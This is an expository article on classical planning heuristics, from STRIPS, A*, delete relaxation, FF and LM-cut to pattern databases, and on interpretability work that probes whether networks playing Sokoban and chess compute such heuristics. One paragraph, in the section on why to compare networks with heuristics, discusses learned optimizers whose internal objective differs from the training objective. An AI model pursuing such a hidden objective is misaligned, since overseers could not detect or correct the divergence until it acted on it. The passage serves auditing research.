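# Classical planning heuristics and what learned planners compute internally

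## Planning tasks, search, and networks that plan without a search program

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a description of a starting state, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, ideally at the lowest total cost. One effective family of planners uses a heuristic, a function that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from a given state.

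Neural networks can also learn puzzles and board games that seem to require planning, and some play well without running a search program. Researchers have partly analyzed the internals of networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a chess network, and networks that solve mazes. The question is whether these networks compute anything that resembles a planner's heuristic.

### Planning tasks and the cost-to-go

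Planning tasks are usually written in STRIPS, a formalism that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. In the version used by *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025), a task consists of a set F of facts, a set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A state is the set of facts that are true, and every fact outside the set is false. Each action a has preconditions, add effects (facts it makes true), delete effects (facts it makes false) and a cost c(a). If the preconditions hold in state s, applying a removes the deleted facts and then inserts the added ones, which gives the new state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing every fact in G, where each action's preconditions hold when it is applied. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

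In a corridor with squares a, b and c from left to right, suppose the player is on a, a box is on b, and c is empty. The action "push right" has the preconditions player-at-a, box-at-b and clear-c. It adds player-at-b, box-at-c and clear-a, and deletes all three preconditions. Delete effects cause much of the difficulty of planning, because an action can delete a fact that a later action needs.

The true cost-to-go of a state s, written h*(s), is the lowest cost of any plan from s to the goal, or infinity if no plan exists. It depends on the cost the task assigns to each action. If pushes have cost 1 and walking has cost 0, h* is the minimum number of pushes needed to reach the goal. If every step has cost 1, h* is the minimum number of moves of any kind, which can rank the same positions differently.

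Finding h* for the start state means finding the cost of an optimal solution, which is hard in general. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) cites Bylander's 1994 result that planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and it is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE also translates efficiently into it. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems quickly in all cases.

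Planners therefore use a heuristic h, which gives each state s a number (or infinity) as an estimate of h*(s). *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (2019) defines a heuristic as admissible if it never overestimates, so h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state. A simple heuristic counts the goal facts that are still false. In Sokoban this is the number of targets without a box, and it is admissible if each push costs 1, because a push moves only one box and so fills at most one target. It is a poor guide, though, because a box ten squares from its target counts the same as a box right next to it. In other tasks, where one action can achieve several goal facts at once, the count can overestimate.

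### How search uses a heuristic

Best-first search keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a state means applying every applicable action to it and adding the resulting states to the list. Greedy best-first search always expands the state with the lowest h. A* expands the state with the lowest f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest route to s found so far.

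For example, suppose two actions lead out of the start state, each of cost 1, one to state X and the other to state Y. A single action then reaches the goal, at cost 5 from X or cost 2 from Y. The heuristic gives h(X) = 1 and h(Y) = 2, so it underestimates the remaining cost from X by 4 and is exact for Y.

- Greedy search expands X, which puts the goal on the list with h = 0. It takes the goal next and stops with a plan of cost 6.
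- A* also expands X first, since f(X) = 1 + 1 = 2 and f(Y) = 1 + 2 = 3. But the goal now enters the list with f = 6, so Y comes before it. Expanding Y uncovers a route of cost 3, and A* returns that one.

A* with an admissible heuristic finds an optimal plan whenever a plan exists (Bettker, Minini and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning*). Suppose A* is about to accept a plan of cost C although a cheaper plan exists. Some state on the cheaper plan is still on the list, and its f is below C because h never exceeds the true remaining cost, so A* would have taken that state first. This assumes that A* returns to a state when it finds a cheaper way there. Greedy search doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, though it often finds some plan much sooner.

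The closer h is to h*, the fewer states a search usually has to expand, although Bettker and colleagues point out exceptions. If every action has a positive cost, a planner that knew h* could avoid search entirely by taking, in each state, an action whose cost plus the h* of the next state equals the h* of the current one. A network that only picks moves could therefore, in principle, contain a heuristic. Some of the most successful heuristics come from solving a simplified version of the task. Delete relaxation ignores what actions undo, and pattern databases store the solution costs of a task that keeps only some of the variables.

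### Sokoban

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981, and researchers have since used it as a standard test of planning. The player moves up, down, left or right around a warehouse of walls and floor squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is empty. The player cannot pull boxes or push more than one at a time. The level is solved when every target square holds a box.

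The player cannot pull boxes, so some pushes cannot be undone. A box pushed into a corner between two walls will stay there, and if the corner is not a target, the level may be lost. *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (Brunner, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses another simple case, in which the player can never move a block that is part of a 2×2 square of blocks. In planning terms, these mistakes lead to states where h* is infinite. Many are harder to spot than a box stuck in a corner, because each box may still be movable even though no sequence of pushes solves the level.

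The proofs that Sokoban is hard also depend on irreversibility. Culberson proved in the late 1990s that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete by building positions that imitate a computer with limited memory. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives an alternative proof that needs no fixed walls. In both constructions, the rules allow pushes that the player cannot later reverse and that make the level unsolvable, so no plan can contain them. Brunner and colleagues have since solved a problem that had been open for 25 years by proving PSPACE-completeness for a game with no fixed walls or targets, in which the player only has to reach a certain square.

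These results concern boards of unlimited size, but the networks play on small ones. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated levels of 10×10 squares with four boxes and an outer ring that is always wall. Four identical boxes and a player can be arranged on the remaining 64 squares in at most about 38 million ways. A computer can calculate h* exactly for every arrangement, so the true distance is available for comparison, which is rare in planning research.

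### Networks that choose moves

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Model-based agents plan with an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions. MuZero, for example, applies Monte Carlo tree search to its model, which means it samples many continuations and explores the promising ones most. Model-free agents have no explicit model and no planning program. Guez and colleagues trained a model-free agent on Sokoban. Their agent, the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), is a recurrent network built from standard convolutional parts.

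Networks of this kind typically end in two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible action. The value head estimates the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. In the actor-critic training that Guez and colleagues used, each update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the value head predicted, and less probable if it turned out worse.

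The rewards in Sokoban show why a value head is a natural place to look for a distance estimate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) lists them as −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Without discounting, a level that starts with all four boxes off target and takes n steps to solve earns 14 − 0.1n. If the agent played perfectly, n would be the distance to the goal, and the value would fall by 0.1 for each additional step of distance. But the value head predicts the return of the network's own play, including its detours and failures, so its estimate need not match h* exactly.

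The chess network is Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela. Its policy head gives a distribution over legal moves, and its value head predicts the outcome of the game. Calling it model-free would be misleading because its training relied on search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the training games come from a tree search and the policy head learns to reproduce how often that search visited each move. Researchers who study the network switch the external search off and let it choose a move in one pass. It therefore counts as a learned planner in the same sense as the Sokoban network, since no hand-written search runs when it chooses a move.

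Whether such a network "plans" depends partly on the definition. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to generalise to new layouts, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to influence what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of intended actions, from a search algorithm, which considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This distinction matters here because a network could hold a single plan and act on it without scoring any alternatives.

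### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Papers on chess networks use "heuristic" to mean a rule of thumb, which is quite different from a planner's estimate. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ask whether networks look ahead or rely on "simple heuristics". Their example is a network that plays a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) because the pattern on the board looks right. Sandmann and colleagues also use the word this way, for instance to describe a preference for captures in Leela's early layers.

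In classical planning, a "heuristic" estimates the distance to the goal, so finding one inside a network would be evidence that the network has some of the components of planning. In the chess papers, however, "heuristics" are the alternative explanation to planning. From here on, "heuristic" means an estimate of the cost to the goal, and "rule of thumb" means a shallow preference based on how the current state looks.

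### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A linear probe multiplies the activations by one learned vector per possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the DRC network's activations at each square to predict in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the probes were not just working out the answer themselves. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

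To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs that differ in a small but important way, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output changes. When Jenner and colleagues patched the layer 10 activation in Leela for the square where the player's following move would land, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For the second input, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network, hoping to isolate more than rules of thumb.

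Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased what 59 channels of the DRC network had carried over from earlier steps, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 channels that they did not think held the plan lowered it by 10.5%. Removing more channels might do more damage regardless of what they contain, so they also tested a random 37 of the 59, and the solve rate still dropped by 41.3%.

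### Why compare networks with planning heuristics

"The network plans" is a vague hypothesis that many different mechanisms would fit, whereas a planning heuristic is an exact function whose errors can be worked out in advance. Hoffmann and Nebel give a small example in which two goals need one action each, both actions need the same fact P, and a third action supplies P. The planner HSP estimates the number of actions for each goal separately and adds them to get 4, although three actions are enough. A network that computed this sum should make the same overestimate in the same states, and a network that had learned h* should not. AI safety gives another reason to look for such a function. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well on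 an objective represented inside it. They worry that training could produce a network that is an optimizer but whose objective differs from the one it was trained on. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might have learned to reach red things instead. Its behaviour would not reveal the difference until the doors were another colour, so an auditor would want to find the quantity by which the network ranks its options. In a classical planner that quantity is easy to find because it is the heuristic, alone or added to the cost so far. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC network is already a small, harmless optimizer, and that the values it assigns to paths leave out the per-step penalty in its training reward.

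## Delete relaxation: estimates that ignore what actions undo

A general planner has to derive its heuristic from the task description, because the same program may be used for tasks as different as running a warehouse and an airport. The delete relaxation removes every action's delete effects, so a fact that becomes true stays true. The cost of a plan for this easier task serves as the estimate. In a box-pushing puzzle, a player who walks to the next square is then on both squares, and a pushed box occupies both its old and new squares.

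### The relaxed task and its optimal cost

The relaxed version of an action keeps the action's preconditions, add effects and cost but drops its delete effects. A relaxed plan for a state s is a sequence of actions whose relaxed versions lead from s to the goal. The heuristic value h+(s) is the lowest cost of any relaxed plan for s, or infinity if none exists.

h+ is admissible because every real plan is also a relaxed plan. Imagine running a real plan in both versions of the task side by side. Both start in the same state and each step adds the same facts, but only the real version loses any. After every step the relaxed state therefore contains every fact of the real one. The next action's preconditions hold there too, and so do the goal facts at the end. The cheapest relaxed plan can't cost more than the cheapest real plan, which gives h+(s) ≤ h*(s).

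This argument depends on preconditions and goals requiring only that facts be true. When a task also requires some facts to be false, the planner usually adds a new fact, not-B, for each such fact B (Hoffmann 2011, *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*). B and not-B can then both be true in the relaxed task. In relaxed Sokoban, for example, a square can be "clear" and have a box on it at the same time.

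Finding some relaxed plan is easy. The planner keeps applying actions until no new facts appear, and if a goal fact is still missing, the real task has no solution either. Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved this by translating 3SAT into planning. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for m variables satisfies n clauses, each of which lists three acceptable choices. In the translation:

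- one action per variable chooses "true" and another chooses "false", both without preconditions;
- further actions turn either choice into the fact "this variable has a value";
- for each choice that satisfies a clause, an action turns that choice into the fact "this clause is satisfied".

The goal is to give every variable a value and satisfy every clause. With m variables and n clauses, any plan needs at least m actions to choose values, m to record the choices, and n to satisfy the clauses. A plan can include both "true" and "false" for the same variable, but the second choice adds an action. A plan with 2m + n actions therefore exists only if the formula is satisfiable. No action deletes anything, so a fast way to compute h+ would also solve 3SAT quickly. Even though each action has at most one precondition and one effect, it is hard to pick a small set of intermediate facts that serve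 many goals at once.

### A corridor with two boxes

In a corridor one square wide, with squares numbered 1 to 9, the player is on 5. Box A is on 4 and must reach 2, and box B is on 6 and must reach 9. Walking and pushing cost 1 per step. Walking needs a clear square ahead of the player, and pushing needs one ahead of the box.

The best real plan pushes A left twice, which leaves the player on 3. The player then walks back to 5 in two steps and pushes B right three times, so h* = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Starting with B is worse because the player ends up on 8 and needs three steps to get back.

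In the relaxed task, the player is still on square 5 after pushing A, so no walk back is needed. Two pushes of A and three of B are enough. Even a relaxed push moves a box only one square further, so at least five pushes are needed, and h+ = 5.

### Estimates computed in rounds: h-max and h-add

Since h+ is too expensive to compute for every state, planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, estimate a cost g(p) for each fact p separately:

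- g(p) = 0 if p is true in the current state;
- otherwise, g(p) = the minimum of c(a) + g(pre(a)) over all actions a that add p.

Here g(pre(a)) is the estimated cost of achieving all of a's preconditions together. The two heuristics differ only in how they combine the costs of the individual preconditions, with h-max taking the highest and h-add taking the sum. Each heuristic combines the costs of the goal facts in the same way to get its estimate for the state.

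The definition is circular because the cost of one fact depends on the costs of others, so the planner computes the costs in rounds. Facts that are true now start at 0 and all others at infinity. In each round, the planner computes c(a) + g(pre(a)) for every action a, and assigns this value to each fact the action adds if it is lower than the fact's current value. The procedure ends when a round changes nothing. Bonet and Geffner compare it to the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a graph by repeatedly updating each node's distance from those of its neighbours. Here, the neighbours of a fact are the preconditions of the actions that add it, which in Sokoban concern only nearby squares. Each round uses only the neighbours' values, so a goal that needs a long chain of actions gets a finite value only after as many rounds as there are actions in the chain.

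In the corridor, the facts that matter settle in three rounds:

| Fact | Round | Cheapest way to get it | Value in h-max | Value in h-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on 3, player on 4 | 1 | push A from 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B on 7, player on 6 | 1 | push B from 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A on 2 | 2 | push A from 3 | 2 | 3 |
| player on 7 | 2 | walk from 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B on 8 | 2 | push B from 7 | 2 | 3 |
| B on 9 | 3 | push B from 8 | 3 | 6 |

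The last push of B needs the player on 7 and B on 8. Its result, B on 9, costs 1 + max(2, 2) = 3 under h-max and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 under h-add. The goal is to have A on 2 and B on 9, so h-max = max(2, 3) = 3 and h-add = 3 + 6 = 9.

h-max is admissible, because achieving a set of facts can't cost less than achieving its most expensive member. It is also often far too low. Here it ignores box A completely, since B is harder. h-add overshoots because it assumes that every fact needs separate work. B's first push puts the box on 7 and the player on 6 at once, but h-add charges for it three times on the way to B on 9. It also charges for a walk to square 7, where the second push takes the player anyway.

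Such an estimate can still guide search well. HSP, the planner of Bonet and Geffner, used h-add in the 1998 planning competition and solved 82 of the 140 first-round problems, while its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each. In the second round, which had only 15 problems, HSP solved 9 and one rival solved 11. *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* trains a neural network that was inspired by the same update scheme and passes messages from preconditions to add effects.

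### FF: counting the actions in an actual relaxed plan

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF avoids double counting by building a relaxed plan and counting its actions. It first builds layers of facts, starting with the current state as layer 0. Each later layer adds the facts that applicable actions can make true, and FF stops at the first layer that contains all the goals. If every action costs 1, a fact's h-max value is the number of the first layer that contains it.

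FF then works backward from the last layer. For each goal fact, it picks an action that adds the fact and puts that action's preconditions on the list of facts still to achieve, each at the layer where it first appeared. If several actions add the fact, FF picks the one whose preconditions have the smallest sum of layer numbers. It also marks everything the chosen action adds as achieved, so an action that adds several needed facts is counted only once. Without delete effects, no two choices can conflict, so FF never has to backtrack and the computation takes polynomial time. In the earlier example of two goals that share a precondition, FF finds the correct value of 3, where HSP's sum gave 4.

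The plan FF finds may not be the shortest relaxed plan, because FF chooses each action locally. In the corridor, the plan's length depends on the order in which FF handles the facts in layer 2. If it handles "B is at 8" first, it picks a push that also puts the player on 7, and the plan has 5 actions. If it handles "the player is at 7" first, it picks the walk, because walking has easier preconditions than pushing. It still needs the push to get B to 8, so the plan has 6 actions.

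A common variant chooses supporting actions by their h-add values instead. Walking to 7 has an h-add value of 2 and pushing has a value of 3, so this variant always includes the walk and gives an estimate of 6. Neither version of FF is admissible, since a relaxed plan with unnecessary actions can be longer than the shortest real plan. FF also uses the relaxed plan to derive a short list of promising next actions, called helpful actions.

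### LM-cut: adding up unavoidable costs

Planners that want optimal solutions need an admissible estimate that is closer to h+ than h-max. Helmert and Domshlak (2009), in *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions*, introduced one called LM-cut, short for landmark cut. A landmark, in their sense, is a set of actions of which every plan must contain at least one. If the cheapest action in a landmark costs 2, every plan costs at least 2. LM-cut finds one landmark after another:

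1. It computes h-max for all facts and stops if the value of the goal is 0.
2. For each action it keeps only the precondition with the highest h-max value, and it reduces the goal to its most expensive fact in the same way. It then draws an arrow from each remaining precondition to each fact the action adds.
3. It marks as the goal zone all facts from which zero-cost arrows lead to the goal fact. Every route from the start has to enter this zone somewhere, so the actions whose arrows lead into it from outside, on routes from the start, form a landmark.
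4. It adds the cost of the landmark's cheapest action to the estimate, subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the landmark, and returns to step 1.

The subtraction keeps the total admissible, because the landmarks containing an action can never together add more to the total than that action's original cost. In the corridor, the first landmark contains only the push that takes B from 8 to 9. It contributes 1, and h-max falls from 3 to 2. If LM-cut breaks ties in favour of box positions, four more rounds account for the other four pushes, and the estimate reaches h+ = 5.

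Helmert and Domshlak compared these estimates with h+ on the starting states of benchmark tasks where they could compute h+. LM-cut was off by 2.5% on average and h-max by 68.5%. With A*, LM-cut solved 450 tasks within 30 minutes each, compared with 294 for h-max and 273 for search without a heuristic. In the Openstacks domain, however, A* finished sooner with h-max than with LM-cut, even though it expanded more states, because h-max takes so little time to compute.

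LM-cut underestimates h+ when its subtraction handles overlapping landmarks badly. *Strengthening Landmark Heuristics via Hitting Sets* shows that h+ exactly equals the minimum cost of a hitting set for all the landmarks of the relaxed task. A hitting set is a set of actions that includes at least one from every landmark.

### What the relaxation loses and what it keeps

The two missing steps in the corridor come from the player's return, and their absence also hides which box to push first. Pushing A first leaves a true remaining cost of 6, and pushing B first leaves 7. The estimates for the two resulting states are:

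| | After pushing A | After pushing B |
|---|---|---|
| h* | 6 | 7 |
| h-max | 4 | 3 |
| h+ | 5 | 5 |
| FF with additive supporters | 6 | 5 |
| h-add | 10 | 8 |

h+ rates the two states as equal, and the three cheaper estimates all prefer the worse one. Pushing A takes the player a step away from B, and B's chain of pushes is the longer one. h-add charges for that extra step again at each link in the chain, so the value for B rises steeply. A greedy search with any of these three would expand the wrong state first. Abstractions, which simplify a task by merging states, make different errors in the same corridor.

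The relaxation can give a finite estimate for a task that has no solution. If box B is removed and the goal is to get box A to 6, the task is unsolvable because the player is on the right of the box and can't get past it. The relaxed task still has a solution with four actions. The player pushes A to 3 and stands on 4, then walks on to 3, which still counts as clear. A also still counts as being on 4, so the player can push it right to 5 and then to 6. The estimate is 4, but the true distance to the goal is infinite. The same error occurs in a full Sokoban level when the player pushes a box one square into a dead-end tunnel two squares deep.

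Boxes can also share squares in the relaxed task. If the goal is written so that each box must stand on some target, two boxes can both use the same one, even if the other target is out of reach. If it is written so that each target must hold some box, a single box can fill two targets by sliding across the first to the second.

The relaxation preserves everything that no action can change. Walls stay in place, so the player and the boxes still have to go around them. A box stuck in a corner stays stuck in the relaxed task, because any push would need a square occupied by a wall. If that box has to reach a target, all the estimates in this family are infinite, and a planner can discard the state at once. The same holds for a 2×2 block of boxes, since no box in it can be the first to move. But if the goal only requires each target to hold a box, another box may be able to reach the stuck box's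 target in the relaxed task, so the estimates can be finite even when the real task is unsolvable.

### Where ignoring deletes works

In a study that first appeared in 2005, Hoffmann examined how much such errors matter across 30 planning domains, including every domain used in the first four international competitions. He treated the states of a task as a landscape whose height is h+, and examined how easily a search can get downhill. A local minimum is a region from which a search must go up before it can reach lower ground. A bench is a flat region from which it can reach lower ground without going up. The exit distance of a state is the number of steps to the nearest state at the same height with a lower neighbour.

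This distance matters because of how FF searches. Enforced hill-climbing runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there, and starts again. The time a breadth-first search takes grows exponentially with depth, so the method is fast only if a better state is always near.

In the corridor with both boxes, the start state lies on a bench with exit distance 2. h+ first drops after three actions, two pushes of A and one step back, so enforced hill-climbing with h+ pushes the boxes in the right order and finds the 7-step plan. With the additive version of FF, the estimate drops from 6 to 5 as soon as the player pushes B, so the search commits to that push and finds an 8-step plan.

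Hoffmann proved the following about h+:

- In 24 of the 30 domains, h+ is infinite in every state from which the goal is unreachable. The other six have dead ends that h+ fails to recognise.
- In 17 of those 24, a fixed number of steps is enough to escape any local minimum, however large the task. In 13 of them there are no local minima at all.
- In 12 of those 17, a fixed number of steps is also enough to leave any bench. Enforced hill-climbing with h+ would solve all tasks in these domains in polynomial time.

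Most of the proofs consider a case where the first action of an optimal real plan also belongs to an optimal relaxed plan. After the planner carries out that action, the rest of the relaxed plan may need a fact that the action deleted. If a reverse action exists, it can replace the first action in the relaxed plan and restore that fact, so the relaxed plan doesn't get longer. The estimate therefore never rises along the optimal path. Many transport domains fit this pattern. A truck can drive back, and ignoring deletes doesn't change the road map, so distances in the relaxed problem are still correct. If the task is only to find a route through a graph, h+ equals the true distance, because the best route never needs to return to a place it has left.

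The pattern fails where the relaxed plan takes a shortcut that doesn't exist. Hoffmann gives an example with toy blocks in which a robot arm holds block C while B sits on A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. In reality, the arm must first put C down to free itself to move B. In the relaxed task, it can stack C on B and then lift B as if nothing were on top. This relaxed plan has three steps, which gives an estimate of 3, and putting C down, the correct first move, raises the estimate to 4. Similar problems occur in other domains. In the relaxed version of Mystery, trucks never use up fuel, and in that of Airport, two planes that block each other can pass through one another.

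Sokoban was not among the 30 domains, but the tunnel example shows that its levels can contain dead ends that h+ does not detect. This puts it in Hoffmann's hardest class, with Mystery and Airport. Hoffmann also proved that wherever such dead ends exist, some local minimum has no exit. These results describe the worst case, and a planner may still do well on levels where it rarely reaches these dead ends.

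The good results for h+ partly reflect how simple the benchmarks were. Hoffmann points out that in the same 12 easy domains, the crude heuristic of counting unachieved goals also has a fixed limit on how far a search must look, though the limits are much larger. In the Logistics domain, where trucks and planes deliver packages, goal counting may need a breadth-first search 12 steps deep, while h+ needs at most 2.

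FF doesn't compute h+, so the proofs apply to it only indirectly. Both estimates are infinite in exactly the same states, but elsewhere FF's estimate can exceed h+ by any amount. If n packages and n trucks start in one place and the packages have to go to another, one truck can carry them all in 2n + 1 relaxed actions, while FF may use a separate truck for each package and count 3n. Hoffmann sampled states from randomly generated tasks and found that FF's estimate usually kept the shape of the h+ landscape. Among domains where h+ has no local minima, the clear exceptions were the Towers of Hanoi and a key-and-lock puzzle called Grid. In Grid, for up to 62.4% of the sampled states, every path to the goal included a rise in FF's estimate.

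### The family in 2026

Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, tested 19 existing heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. All of them guided the same greedy best-first search. The results for the heuristics in this family, next to their corridor values, were:

| Heuristic | Corridor value (h* = 7) | Admissible | Tasks solved |
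|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 3 | yes | 153 |
| h+ | 5 | yes | 214 |
| LM-cut | 5 | yes | 280 |
| FF | 6 (additive supporters) | no | 350 |
| h-add | 9 | no | 352 |

Search with almost no guidance solved 116 tasks. The test puts admissible heuristics at a disadvantage because greedy search doesn't use their guarantee of never overestimating. The test also shows how much speed matters. Although h+ is at least as accurate as LM-cut in every state, it solved fewer tasks and ran out of time on 329. Among existing heuristics, h-add scored highest, even though its values are often far from the true costs.

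The same study used language models to write new heuristics. In each step, a model rewrote the C++ code of an existing heuristic. An automatic test scored the result on up to 100 training tasks, and an archive kept the best programs at different trade-offs between accuracy and speed. Some runs started from FF and others from a trivial heuristic that only distinguishes goal states from non-goal states.

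Starting from FF produced little new. The best of the resulting programs solved 352 tasks. It returns exactly the same values as FF but runs faster, because it stops the forward pass once it has reached all the goals and does less cleanup between states.

The best program overall solved 368 tasks and came from a run with the trivial starting point. It is also a version of FF, although nobody had shown the models FF's code during that run. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised the algorithm. The program adds two penalties to FF's estimate, one for unachieved goals and one for variables that several actions in the relaxed plan change. The second penalty doubles if the variable appears in the goal, and it roughly accounts for the conflicts that the relaxation ignores. In the corridor it would apply repeatedly, since every action in the relaxed plan moves the player, even though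 only the walk back requires extra actions.

Gestrin and Seipp ran each setting only three times, so the advantage of the trivial starting point is uncertain. The new heuristics aren't admissible. Two of the other evolved programs that Gestrin and Seipp highlight add up weighted distances for each goal variable instead of using relaxed plans. They solved 333 and 306 tasks, fewer than plain FF.

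## Pattern databases and other abstractions: estimates from a smaller problem

Delete relaxation keeps every detail of a state but ignores the facts that actions make false. An abstraction instead drops details of the state, so that many states become one. The planner then solves this smaller task exactly and uses the solution's cost as its estimate.

### Merging states

An abstraction is a function α that maps each state s to an abstract state α(s). Whenever an action leads from s to t in the real task, it also leads from α(s) to α(t) in the abstract task, at the same cost. Every goal state maps to an abstract goal. The heuristic value of s is the cost of the cheapest path from α(s) to an abstract goal.

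This value is admissible because applying α to each state along a real plan gives a path of the same cost to an abstract goal. An optimal abstract path therefore can't cost more than an optimal real plan. It can cost less, because an abstract path can arrive at one of two merged states and continue from the other, which a real plan can't do.

The simplest abstractions are projections. They are easiest to define when states are described by variables with several values, such as the positions of the player and each box. A pattern is a subset of these variables, and the projection onto it ignores all the others. States with the same values for the pattern's variables merge, and actions keep only the preconditions and effects that involve those variables. In the nine-square corridor, the projection onto box A has nine abstract states, one for each square. The box can move left or right at a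 cost of 1 per square, because the projection ignores the requirement that the player stand behind it.

A pattern database is a table with the exact cost for every abstract state. The planner fills it before the main search begins, by working backward:

1. It gives every abstract goal the value 0 and every other abstract state the value infinity.
2. It takes the unprocessed state with the lowest value and looks at each action that leads into it. The state where that action starts gets the action's cost plus the value just taken, if this is lower than its current value.
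3. It repeats step 2 until only states with infinite values are left. No abstract path leads from these to a goal.

During the main search, each estimate takes one lookup, whereas FF and LM-cut do their whole computation again in every state.

### From sliding tiles to Rubik's Cube

The method comes from research on puzzles. In the 15-puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 frame with one empty square, and the player must put them in order. The usual estimate of the moves remaining was the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. Culberson and Schaeffer (1998), in *Pattern Databases*, instead stored the exact number of moves needed to place seven of the tiles and the empty square, regardless of where the other eight tiles ended up. They built one table for the tiles along the right and bottom edges (the "fringe") and another for a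 block of tiles in a corner. Each table had 518,918,400 entries and took less than an hour to compute on a machine with 128 processors.

They tested the tables with iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), a version of A* that needs very little memory. It runs repeated depth-first searches that abandon any path whose g + h exceeds a limit, and it raises the limit after each failed search. On 100 standard positions, IDA* with the Manhattan distance searched 36.3 billion nodes in total. The fringe table cut this by a factor of 346 and the corner table by a factor of 437. Using half of each table, to save memory, cut it by a factor of 1,038. The fringe table raised the estimate for the starting positions by only 6.3 moves on average, but search grows exponentially with depth, so a few moves make a large difference.

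The choice of pattern matters a great deal. Culberson and Schaeffer found that the best patterns leave a puzzle that can be finished with little disturbance to the tiles already in place. For example, once the fringe tiles are in place, only a 3×3 puzzle remains. A general planner has to find good patterns without human intuition about the puzzle. *Domain-Independent Construction of Pattern Database Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Planning* (Haslum, Botea and colleagues, 2007) presents a way to select them automatically.

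*Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) used such tables to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 reachable states. One table covered the eight corner pieces and had 88,179,840 entries. Two more each covered six edge pieces and had 42,577,920 entries. The three tables took up 82 megabytes. Of ten random cubes, one needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. Korf estimated that a search to depth 18 would take less than four weeks with the tables, compared with over 250 years with a Manhattan distance for the cube.

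Korf also gave a rough argument for how search time depends on memory. If a task has n states and each has about b useful successors, a typical solution has a length of about d = log_b n, the depth at which the search tree has about n nodes. By the same reasoning, a table with m entries has an average value of about e = log_b m. If the heuristic removes the last e levels of the search, the number of nodes is about b^(d−e) = n/m, so doubling the memory should halve the time. Both steps are approximations, but their errors partly cancel. The formula predicts about 250 billion nodes for Korf's cubes, and the measured average was 353 billion. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables for the cube and found that the relation still held for tables a thousand times larger.

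### When estimates may be added

With several tables, a planner can always take the highest value, since the maximum of admissible estimates is admissible. Korf had to do this because every twist of the cube moves four corner pieces and four edge pieces, so a sum would count many twists twice. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2004) shows how to divide a problem into separate parts whose costs can be added without overestimating. In the 15-puzzle, each move slides one tile, so if no tile belongs to two tables and each table counts only the moves of its own tiles, the sum counts each move at most once.

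The same idea works in the corridor, where the player starts on 5, box A has to go from 4 to 2, and box B from 6 to 9:

| Pattern | Table entries | Estimate (h* = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 9 | 2 |
| Box B | 9 | 3 |
| Sum of the two single-box estimates | 18 | 5 |
| Player and both boxes | 504 | 7 |

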